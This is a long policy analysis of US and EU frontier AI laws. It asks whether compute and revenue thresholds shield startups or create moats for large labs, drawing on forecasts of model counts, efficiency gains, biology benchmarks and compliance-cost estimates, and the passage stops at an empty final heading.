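Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, calls for evaluators embedded in companies and legal limits on the pace of development, in addition to the compulsory testing he proposed in June. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay may have set the company back considerably against its competitors, since he says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't check whether the schedule would have slipped anyway. The company had gone public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

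Amodei wrote that the regulation Anthropic supports "applies entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". In a reply that Hot Air quotes at length, Sacks objected to the draft bill's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. He wrote that current frontier models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, so the threshold is 1% of the real frontier, and that even California and New York chose 10^26. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean commentary, also quotes his claim that a startup adapting an open model at the bill's threshold "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". The "presumably" is warranted, because the answer depends on how the bill defines a developer and whom it exempts.

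Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, accepted that the rules would cover only frontier labs but still objected to them. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that labs with armies of lawyers would write the rules and then shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had not said who would control the regulators. His concern is who will hold power in the future, which a generous exemption today wouldn't address.

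Other critics, several of them collected in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), thought Amodei had asked for too little. Bullock liked the essay but wrote that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill, its own draft, and that the draft attempted none of what the essay recommends. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warned of "safety-washing or regulatory capture" in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. By capture they mean rules that are too easy on large firms. Such rules would not create a cost moat, unlike the ones Sacks calls capture, which are too hard on small firms.

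### From motive to effect

On a March 2026 podcast, which MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes, Sacks allowed that Anthropic might have acted from ideology, but said its policy still "plays into the hands of the big companies and creates moats". On that view, his argument has to rest on what the rules would cost and whom they would cover, not on Anthropic's motive.

Some critics who believe Amodei is sincere reach a similar conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei means what he writes and that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make other companies adopt practices it already has. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, also thinks the labs' safety views are "very genuinely held", but he fears a "safety cartel". In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*,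 he adds that the labs don't have large moats now, which gives them a reason to want one.

Companies can also support good rules for selfish reasons. DuPont, a leading maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, came to support international limits on them in the late 1980s, when it expected to sell the substitutes. The limits were still a good idea, and the ozone layer is recovering.

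Endorsements are poor evidence even of what a company expects to gain. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a lab does or doesn't expect a bill to hurt its rivals more than itself. Suppose too that labs expecting this advantage would endorse the bill 80% of the time, and that other labs would endorse it 60% of the time, out of conviction or for their reputation. An endorsement then raises the observer's estimate that the lab expects an advantage from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. A refusal lowers it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 33%. The percentages are invented, but if conviction and reputation often lead labs to endorse bills, opposition is stronger evidence than support. The opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta to SB 1047 is therefore better evidence against an expected moat than Anthropic's support for SB 53 is for one. Their opposition isn't conclusive, because a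 lab might expect a bill to hurt its rivals more than itself and still prefer no bill.

Companies also have much influence that doesn't appear in their public positions. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, 15 of whom described agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. An interview study this small can't measure how common or effective these methods are, and the experts were giving their impressions. Still, if they are right, a company could steer lawmakers towards biological risk and away from, say, market concentration without taking a position on any bill. The experts' fear of weak rules is closer to Bullock's reading of Anthropic than to Sacks's.

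Bullock has suggested that somebody write the strong federal bill Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic then publicly support or oppose it, which he considers a better way to learn what the company wants. He predicts that Anthropic would fight the bill, but says he would love to be wrong.

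## Which developers the laws cover

Almost none of these laws affect a new AI company. In California, New York and Illinois, most duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The European Union's heaviest duties apply above 10^25 FLOP, regardless of revenue. The moat argument therefore fits the EU's law better than any American law, although most of the critics are arguing about US federal proposals.

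### What is in force in December 2026

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced much of New York's text with California's. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

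The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Congress has passed no comparable law. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws with an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, but none of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. The leading bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech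 Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline, without new bill text, that would let stronger state laws survive. The bill lapses unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

The table describes the July text of the FRONTIER Act. It also includes the framework Anthropic (2026) published in June, which is only a proposal and is separate from the draft bill Politico obtained in October.

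| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Company size | Biological and chemical duties | Lighter tier | Maximum penalty | University and open-source exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million a year | Publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, including weapons; summarise risk assessments; report incidents in 15 days | Smaller developers above 10^26: basic release report and incident reports | $1 million per violation, large developers only | None |
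| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Same as California, but incidents in 72 hours; registration | Same as California, but incidents in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | Accredited New York universities doing academic research; none for open source |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Same as California | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Same as New York | $1 million, then $3 million | None in its definitions |
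| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents; the Code lists chemical and biological risks | Other general-purpose models: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data. The Code also allows small firms simpler procedures | €15 million or 3% of world turnover, whichever is higher | Models solely for scientific research; open-source models escape the documentation duties, but only below the systemic-risk level |
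| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months. Large: revenue over $50 million and AI spending of $1 billion. Very large: over $5 billion and $10 billion | Large: framework, yearly audit, registration. Very large: also a licensed verifier's report at least every six months | Other developers above 10^26: release report and incident reports in 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | None |
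| Anthropic framework (proposal) | 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research spending over $1 billion, a year | Test for biological weapons risk, publish the results, engage an independent evaluator | None; smaller firms owe nothing | No figure; rises with repeat violations and global revenue | None |

Representative Ted Lieu's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets a higher bar than any of these. It would apply only if training the system cost more than $100 million in computing and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

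### How much biology is in the duties

The state laws define a catastrophic risk as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. One way a model could do this is by giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The laws exclude information that is publicly available in a similar form, so they apply the idea of uplift. The FRONTIER Act drops "expert-level" and covers any weapons assistance that isn't publicly available, so it could include help that a specialist would find elementary.

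None of the state laws specifies which biology tests a developer must run. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that both laws refer to assessments without requiring any particular test. A large developer decides what level of capability is concerning, describes how it checks for it, and faces a fine if it doesn't follow its own description. One company could run ten evaluations and another two, and both could comply. For the moat argument, this means the legal minimum may cost far less than what the leading labs do.

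Smaller developers above 10^26 FLOP have much lighter duties. Their release report includes details such as a contact address, the release date and the intended uses. Gluck's table also lists them as having to summarise their risk assessments, but SB 53 and the New York and Illinois texts require this only of large developers. Under the California and New York texts, only large developers can be fined, so smaller ones face no fine for breaching their duties.

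The FRONTIER Act is harsher here. It allows fines of up to $1 million for any developer above 10^26 FLOP, and each day counts as a new violation. A small company that published its release report 30 days late could in theory owe $30 million. Courts rarely impose the maximum, but a startup's lawyer would still have to warn the company about it.

### Details that move the boundary

All three state laws and the FRONTIER Act count the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) together with that of the original training run. A developer that trains a model with 8×10^25 FLOP and later uses 3×10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning reaches a total of 1.1×10^26 and crosses the threshold without training a new model.

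David Sacks criticized Anthropic's draft bill over whether a startup that adapts somebody else's model must count the compute used to train the original. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing (10^26 FLOP) to train the model. The count therefore depends on the startup's own work, and a startup that adds a little fine-tuning isn't covered. California's definition is similar. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is less explicit, at least in the engrossed version that preceded the governor's signature, and so is the FRONTIER Act. The same reading seems more natural for both, since a startup that spends a tiny fraction of 10^26 FLOP hasn't trained a model with 10^26. Anthropic's June framework doesn't discuss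 adapted models, but its size test would exclude nearly any startup that makes them.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a firm that modifies a model becomes its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the firm can't find out how much compute the original training used for a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

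In New York, a model's original developer may have to report an incident even after an outsider has changed the model. Hochul's signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), allows the developer in that case to describe the limits of what it knows. This concession matters most to open-weight developers.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which can transfer much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no such clause, and neither do California's or Illinois's definitions. The FRONTIER Act addresses distillation only in an emergency. If the Commerce Secretary suspends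 a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the order also applies to versions that others have fine-tuned, compressed or merged, and to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs.

Counting affiliates' revenue closes the loophole that the American scrap dealers used when they split their companies in two. The state laws count the revenue of everyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer. The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates, but it defines them only as entities connected "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent company that owns the lab directly, which is probably a drafting mistake. Anthropic's framework doesn't mention affiliates, so a company could try to avoid coverage by putting its model in a subsidiary with little revenue.

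The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its size, benchmark results and reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. An efficient small developer could therefore face the full set of duties if its model became popular.

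### Four imaginary developers

Suppose first that a startup earning 5 million dollars a year downloads an open-weight model whose developer used 2×10^26 FLOP, and fine-tunes it for chemists with 10^23. It owes nothing under the state laws, the ordinary duties of the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's framework. In Europe it would have to use about 6.7×10^25 FLOP, some 670 times as much as it does, before it became the model's provider. Its remaining exposure is an emergency order against the original model. The FRONTIER Act would extend that order to the startup's version, yet the people it binds are the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. Whether an independent startup could keep selling is unclear, and I would expect few customers to wait for the answer. <br>

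## How long compute thresholds keep startups out

No known model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP of training compute when President Biden's 2023 executive order adopted that threshold. The first came out in February 2025. More developers cross a fixed threshold every year, while the models below it become more capable. Over time, the rules therefore cover smaller firms and miss more of the models that could help an attacker.

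### Counting the models

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, reviewed publicly known models up to mid-2025. It found 33 that had probably used at least 10^25 FLOP in training, and 22 more that it thought fell short but couldn't rule out. Only xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose figure Epoch labels speculative, appeared to exceed 10^26. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch often had to infer it from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

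The 33 models came from 12 developers, not all of them large companies. Inflection reported using exactly 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2, and Epoch estimates that Mistral Large 2 used about 2.1×10^25. Mistral is a French startup, so at least one young European company had passed the EU threshold before the duties began in August 2025, though its models were far below the American threshold.

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast these totals to 2028 in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that all the computing used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, with 40% going to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took most of the computing. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with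 varying assumptions. The table gives the median total number of models by the end of each year and the range containing 90% of the results.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its range. But they had fitted the method to data from those same years, so this was an easy test. Epoch's mid-2025 count is a fairer one. It found 33 models, about halfway between the median forecasts for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. At 10^26, Epoch found two models, slightly fewer than forecast.

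Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead projected investment in the largest training run, and estimated that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were 10 and 80. The estimate of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts draw on Epoch's database, so any gaps in it would affect both.

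The forecasts are harder to check for 2026, partly because frontier developers have been publishing fewer details of their training, as Epoch notes. David Sacks claims that current frontier models take about 10^27 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, with a range of zero to five. If several labs have reached that scale, the largest runs have grown at least as fast as Kumar and Manning expected, but this is only a rough check because Sacks is a critic and his figure is a round number.

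For the moat argument, the number of firms matters more than the number of models. Epoch's list had nearly three models per developer. At that ratio, 165 models would mean about 60 developers, and the ratio may rise as the big labs release more models. Kumar and Manning point out that neither the EU nor the US would regulate models offered only in, say, China.

### Which firms cross the line next

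Falling prices push small firms over a compute threshold more slowly than the forecasts might suggest. Epoch's assumptions imply that one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 5×10^14 operations a second in a real training run, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million chip-hours. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, that run costs about $110 million, and a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

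Epoch expects the computing power a dollar buys to grow about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, the price of a given training run takes almost nine years to fall tenfold, so a startup that can afford 10^25 FLOP today would reach 10^26 around 2035 on the same budget. Most of the forecast growth in training compute comes from spending, which has been rising about threefold a year for the largest run. The firms that cross 10^26 FLOP in the next few years will mostly be those that have raised much more money.

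A startup with a few tens of millions of dollars can already reach Europe's compute threshold. In the American states, a startup that crosses 10^26 operations has only the lighter duties until it also passes the revenue threshold.

### How fast capable models slip below the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r every year, one that first needed 10^26 FLOP needs only 10^25 after 1/log₁₀(r) years. Estimates of r range from 3 to 60.

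*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods cut the training compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about 6 a year. The paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. It assumes that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as C = k log F + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The paper estimates k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, which gives a yearly gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But k varied so much between the families that the estimated gain ranges from none to 50 times a year.

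The much-quoted figure of 3 comes from an earlier paper led by Anson Ho and published in 2024. The paper covered models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. An Epoch AI newsletter post gives the figure's 95% range as 1.5 to 64.

The figures of 16 and 60 come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it tracks the smallest training run to have reached each of several capability levels and measures how quickly that record fell. The median rate across levels is a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average, with weights the author chose by judgement, is about 60. The record for one level fell by a factor of 30,000 a year, which the Epoch post treats as an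 obvious outlier, so 16 is the more believable figure. The author's overall guess was 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Range given for the rate | Years at the two ends of that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 1.5–64 | 5.7 and 0.6 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 1–50 | never and 0.6 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 2–200 | 3.3 and 0.4 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 2–200 | 3.3 and 0.4 |

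The higher rates are probably more appropriate for setting a threshold, because they include distilled models, which Ho and colleagues left out. Epoch's post mentions DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. Lawmakers trying to identify who can build a model with a dangerous skill have no reason to ignore distillation, although somebody has to train the large model first.

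However, some of the measured gains may not carry over to smaller runs. In an experiment described in Epoch's post, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If improvements help more at large scale, a startup working at 10^25 FLOP gains less from them than a lab at 10^27, and the table's times are too short. The experiment ran at scales billions of times smaller than a frontier model, so it can't settle the question. Epoch's best guess for the rate is 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. A rate of 10 would make the time exactly one year.

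Grok-3 used about 4.6×10^26 FLOP in February 2025. By December 2026, matching it would take about 6×10^25 FLOP if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, and 1.7×10^25 if it falls by a factor of 6. Both figures are below the 10^26 threshold in the American state laws, so a newcomer could equal a model that was near the frontier less than two years earlier without any duties under those laws.

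Developers can also get more out of a model by letting it work longer on each question. Epoch's post estimates that early "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, gave roughly a tenfold saving in training compute on science and mathematics benchmarks. Thresholds based on training compute don't count the compute used to answer questions, so a customer willing to pay for more of it can get better work out of a model below the threshold.

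### The evidence on biology

Most of these estimates rest on general benchmarks, heavy on mathematics and reasoning, and results could differ in biology. The most direct comparison dates from August 2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. On a test of the practical knowledge biologists usually learn at the bench, it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP includes none from DeepSeek, so R1-0528 was probably trained with less compute than even the European threshold.

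A written test can make models look closer in ability than they are, especially when they all score near the top. OpenAI also retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and reported that it still didn't reach the company's High level, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes.

In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing engineered pandemics, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It found that the model beat every human expert score on its written biology tests. The results on longer tasks that require a series of steps were strong but less conclusive. SecureBio also publishes a dashboard of biology scores for nine model companies over more than three years. Those scores could show how long the smaller companies take to match a leading lab, but not how much compute each model used.

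Four estimates of how far open models trail closed ones range from four months to about a year, and none is specific to biology. The *International AI Safety Report* put the gap at about a year, using Epoch's 2025 data on general ability. By May 2026 Epoch's estimate was four months, according to the title of a finding cited in *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how models refuse dangerous biology requests. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software security, found a lag of about eight months on twelve security benchmarks (range 5.4 to 10 months) and about a year for finding and confirming software flaws at an expert level.

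A lag in months also doesn't show that the follower used less compute. Epoch estimates that Meta used 5.2×10^25 FLOP to train Llama 4 Behemoth, more than was used for several closed models on the list, so an open developer can catch up by spending heavily and become subject to the EU's rules. Efficiency gains and the lag together suggest that a biological skill that first appears in a closed model will appear in open models within about a year, and in models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP within a year or two.

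### The dilemma

Suppose a large lab first reaches some worrying biological skill in January 2027 with 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach the same skill falls sixfold each year, a startup could reproduce it by the spring of 2028 with 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about 8 million dollars in rented computing. The American state laws would impose no requirements on the startup.

Lawmakers would have to lower the compute threshold tenfold and drop the revenue test to cover a company whose training run cost $8 million. That company would then face the illustrative $5 million evaluation bill from earlier sections, which would come close to the moat that critics describe.

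Each side emphasizes the part of this tradeoff that supports its position. Newsom objected that SB 1047 missed small models, Sacks objects that Anthropic's draft would reach too many firms, and supporters of the state laws point to how few companies they cover. They can all be right, because a narrow rule spares startups compliance costs by leaving their models uncovered. But a critic who says the same bill misses small models and reaches too many firms should say which problem they would rather accept.

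Defenders also argue that the first model with a new skill matters most. If the big lab has to test and publish the results, everyone learns that the skill exists before small developers can copy it. Officials then have between a few months and two years to prepare, such as by tightening checks on DNA orders. A yearly rate of 3 gives them a decent amount of time, but a rate of 60 gives them only about seven months, which is less than most legislatures take to pass a law. The argument also works only if the big lab's tests find the skill.

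### Ways out, and what they do to newcomers

A revenue test protects startups most reliably because inflation erodes it slowly. At 2.5% inflation a year, a 500-million-dollar threshold would take 28 years to lose half its real value. A startup that earns 5 million dollars and triples its revenue every year would still have about four years before the heavier duties applied. But a lab could raise billions from investors and train at 10^27 FLOP while selling almost nothing, which is presumably why the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework also use a company's AI spending as a test. Neither a revenue test nor a spending test would cover the startup with the 8-million-dollar model.

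A capability test would apply the duties to any model that can do something dangerous, whatever it cost to train. This addresses the safety problem directly, and a startup building a coding assistant could leave biology data out of its training and probably have no duties. But a developer has to test its model to find out whether the law covers it, so every developer would face the fixed cost of testing. Lawmakers could reduce that cost with a short, cheap test that only high scorers would have to follow up. Compute could also serve as a first filter, which is the role Kumar and Manning see for it.

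Setting the level of a capability test would also be a problem. If the level had been near expert performance on a written biology test, several open models would have met it in August 2025. A fixed capability threshold covers more small developers every year because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. If that cost falls sixfold a year, small developers would cross the threshold much faster than falling chip prices would bring them over a compute threshold. A capability test therefore resolves one half of the dilemma only by bringing more small developers under the rules.

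Periodic revision could raise or lower the threshold. To keep startups exempt, a regulator could cover only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. A newcomer that stayed below that line would never have to comply. But in Epoch's median scenario, the largest training runs grow 4.6 times a year. If the largest run today is 10^27 FLOP, next year's threshold would be 4.6×10^26, and a developer could train with 4×10^26 and stay exempt. If efficiency improved sixfold over that year, its model would match one trained with 2.4×10^27 FLOP today, so the rule would exempt a model better than any it covers now.

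Lowering the threshold to keep pace with capability has the opposite result. To keep covering what 10^26 FLOP could do in 2026, the threshold would have to fall by 2028 to about 3×10^24 FLOP if the compute needed drops sixfold a year, or to 1.1×10^25 if it drops threefold. Small firms could not plan around a threshold that changes that quickly, and investors would have to guess at it. Kumar and Manning note that the EU's AI Office can already raise or lower its threshold.

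### Whether any startup changed its plans

The number of models above a compute threshold can't show whether a rule has deterred anyone. Epoch says its forecast ignores the effect of regulation on the number of models, and Kumar and Manning warn that rules could make companies less willing to release models above the line. If there are 100 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 instead of the forecast 165, regulation could be the reason, but so could a shortage of investment or chips.

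Economists normally look for bunching, meaning an unusual number of firms just under a threshold. Here that would be a cluster of models at 9×10^25 FLOP and a gap just above 10^26. Epoch's benchmark-based estimates are off by a factor of two on average, so they can't distinguish models just below the threshold from those just above it, and a few dozen models are too few to show a clear pattern. Better evidence would come from developers' own compute records, or from asking founders and investors which training runs they considered and dropped.

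## Official and independent estimates of paperwork costs

Published forecasts of the paperwork for a large AI developer range from 300 to 3,000 hours a year, or roughly one employee's work. For a company at the 500-million-dollar revenue threshold in the American state laws, this work would cost at most about 0.14% of revenue. For a small European developer, which no revenue threshold protects, the same work could cost as much as 14%. The forecasts cover writing safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, and sometimes audits, but not the tests and filters that these documents describe. They are weak evidence because they rest on judgements of how long the work should take.

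### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed requiring quarterly reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or acquiring a very large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2024). A company would notify the Bureau by email and then answer detailed questions within 30 days. The questions would cover red-teaming results, including any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state groups to develop, though the proposal would not require companies to run such tests.

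The Bureau forecast 5,000 hours of work a year for all the companies together. It didn't convert the hours into money, break them down by task or explain where the number came from. It had sent companies a mandatory survey on the same subjects in January 2024 and could have asked how long their answers took, but the proposal doesn't mention asking. In January 2025, before the rule took effect, President Trump revoked the order behind it.

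The Bureau expected between zero and 15 companies to share the 5,000 hours. Each would spend 333 hours a year if there were 15, or about two weeks of one person's time every quarter, and 1,000 hours a year if there were five. The Bureau also certified that the rule would not significantly affect small entities, because it reasoned that only well-resourced companies could afford that much computing.

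Three business groups told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart also quotes the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who guessed that each company would pay between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At $148 an hour, a consultant's rate that Rinehart uses elsewhere, the higher figure equals about 5,500 hours for one company, which is more than the Bureau expected the whole industry to spend on the survey.

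### Asking language models to estimate the hours

Rinehart also asked three chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude and Grok) to act as a compliance officer at a company covered by a rule and estimate the hours needed to comply in the first year and in each later year. He did this for the Commerce survey and for two California rules, unrelated to biological risk, under the state's consumer privacy law. One requires a company to assess the risks of the personal data it handles, and the other lets consumers opt out of automated decisions about matters such as jobs and housing.

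| Rule | Official estimate, first year | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 hours | 400–580 hours (range for Claude and Grok together) | 400–580 hours (same range) | 90–250 hours |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 hours | 450–640 hours | 480–730 hours | 80–300 hours |
| Commerce survey of AI developers | 333 hours, if 15 companies share the total | 1,140 hours | 380 hours | 280 hours |

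Rinehart concludes that official figures are systematically too low. His results support this better for later years than for the first. For the privacy assessments, Claude and Grok estimated 150 to 240 hours in each later year and ChatGPT estimated 40 to 150, compared with an official forecast of 18 to 36. But ChatGPT's first-year range for these assessments includes the official figure, and its estimate for the Commerce survey is below the official one. Claude's estimate for that survey, the highest of the three, is close to the official 1,000 hours per company if only five companies had to respond.

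Chatbots have no records of how long compliance takes. Each produces a number that fits the text it learned from, which includes many complaints about regulation, and rewording the request could change that number. Rinehart calls all of the estimates "heroic". He didn't test the method on a rule whose real cost is known.

The official numbers aren't much better. Economists working for California based their estimate of 120 hours on conversations with people in the industry, who may have had reasons to exaggerate. For the rule on automated decisions, they relied mostly on their own understanding of what it would change. Rinehart notes that in 2018 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed 200 federal paperwork estimates. It found that one was too low by as much as $270 million, another was too high by more than 12 million hours, and many rested on an analyst's personal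 judgement. The 120-hour and 580-hour estimates are therefore both guesses.

### RAISE, and the price of an audit

The closest thing to a staffing estimate for a frontier AI law comes from *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), which used the same method. In June 2025, before the legislature passed New York's RAISE Act, Rinehart had chatbots read the bill. They estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so the first year would require about 0.5 to 1.4 full-time employees.

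That bill required regular third-party audits, but the final law doesn't. The estimate therefore fits Illinois's SB 315 better, since that law will require a yearly audit from 2028. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*, California lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns by removing an audit requirement that would have started in 2030 and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Paperwork costs of $700,000 would be 0.7% of revenue at the old threshold and 0.14% at the new one.

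There is little evidence on the cost of the audit itself. Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, ran a similar exercise on AB 1018, a California bill about automated decisions that would have required outside audits from 2030. Claude's estimate of a developer's yearly cost nearly doubled once audits began. Gemini declined to give a figure and called the time needed "highly variable". The estimates also depend heavily on inputs such as the hourly rate, which the chatbots set at between about $65 and $250. Ten-year costs per firm ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million, partly because the lowest figure was for a company using an automated decision system and the highest was for one building it.

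### What the states expect to spend

The fiscal analyses of SB 53 count only the state's costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) forecast that the state's Department of Justice would need eight staff and about $2 million a year. Late amendments then gave much of the work to the Office of Emergency Services, whose costs the forecast had left out. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's request for ten positions and about $2.8 million across both agencies for 2026–27. If SB 53 covers five to eight companies, as Brookings estimated, the state would spend between $350,000 and $560,000 a year on each, which could be more than some of them spend on the paperwork.

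California's taxpayers cover this cost, but New York will charge developers. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the bill that became the final RAISE Act, large developers must pay "pro rata shares" of the full cost of administering the law, and they may not operate a frontier model in the state until they have paid. The clause doesn't define the basis for the shares. Suppose New York's office also costs $2.8 million and covers eight companies. If they pay equal shares, each owes $350,000. If shares follow revenue and the eight earn $500 billion between them (an invented total), a company at the $500 million threshold owes 0.1% of the cost, or $2,800. Equal shares would make the fee a fixed cost, largest relative to revenue for the smallest covered firm, while revenue-based shares would charge every firm the same tiny percentage of its revenue.

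### The bill as a share of revenue

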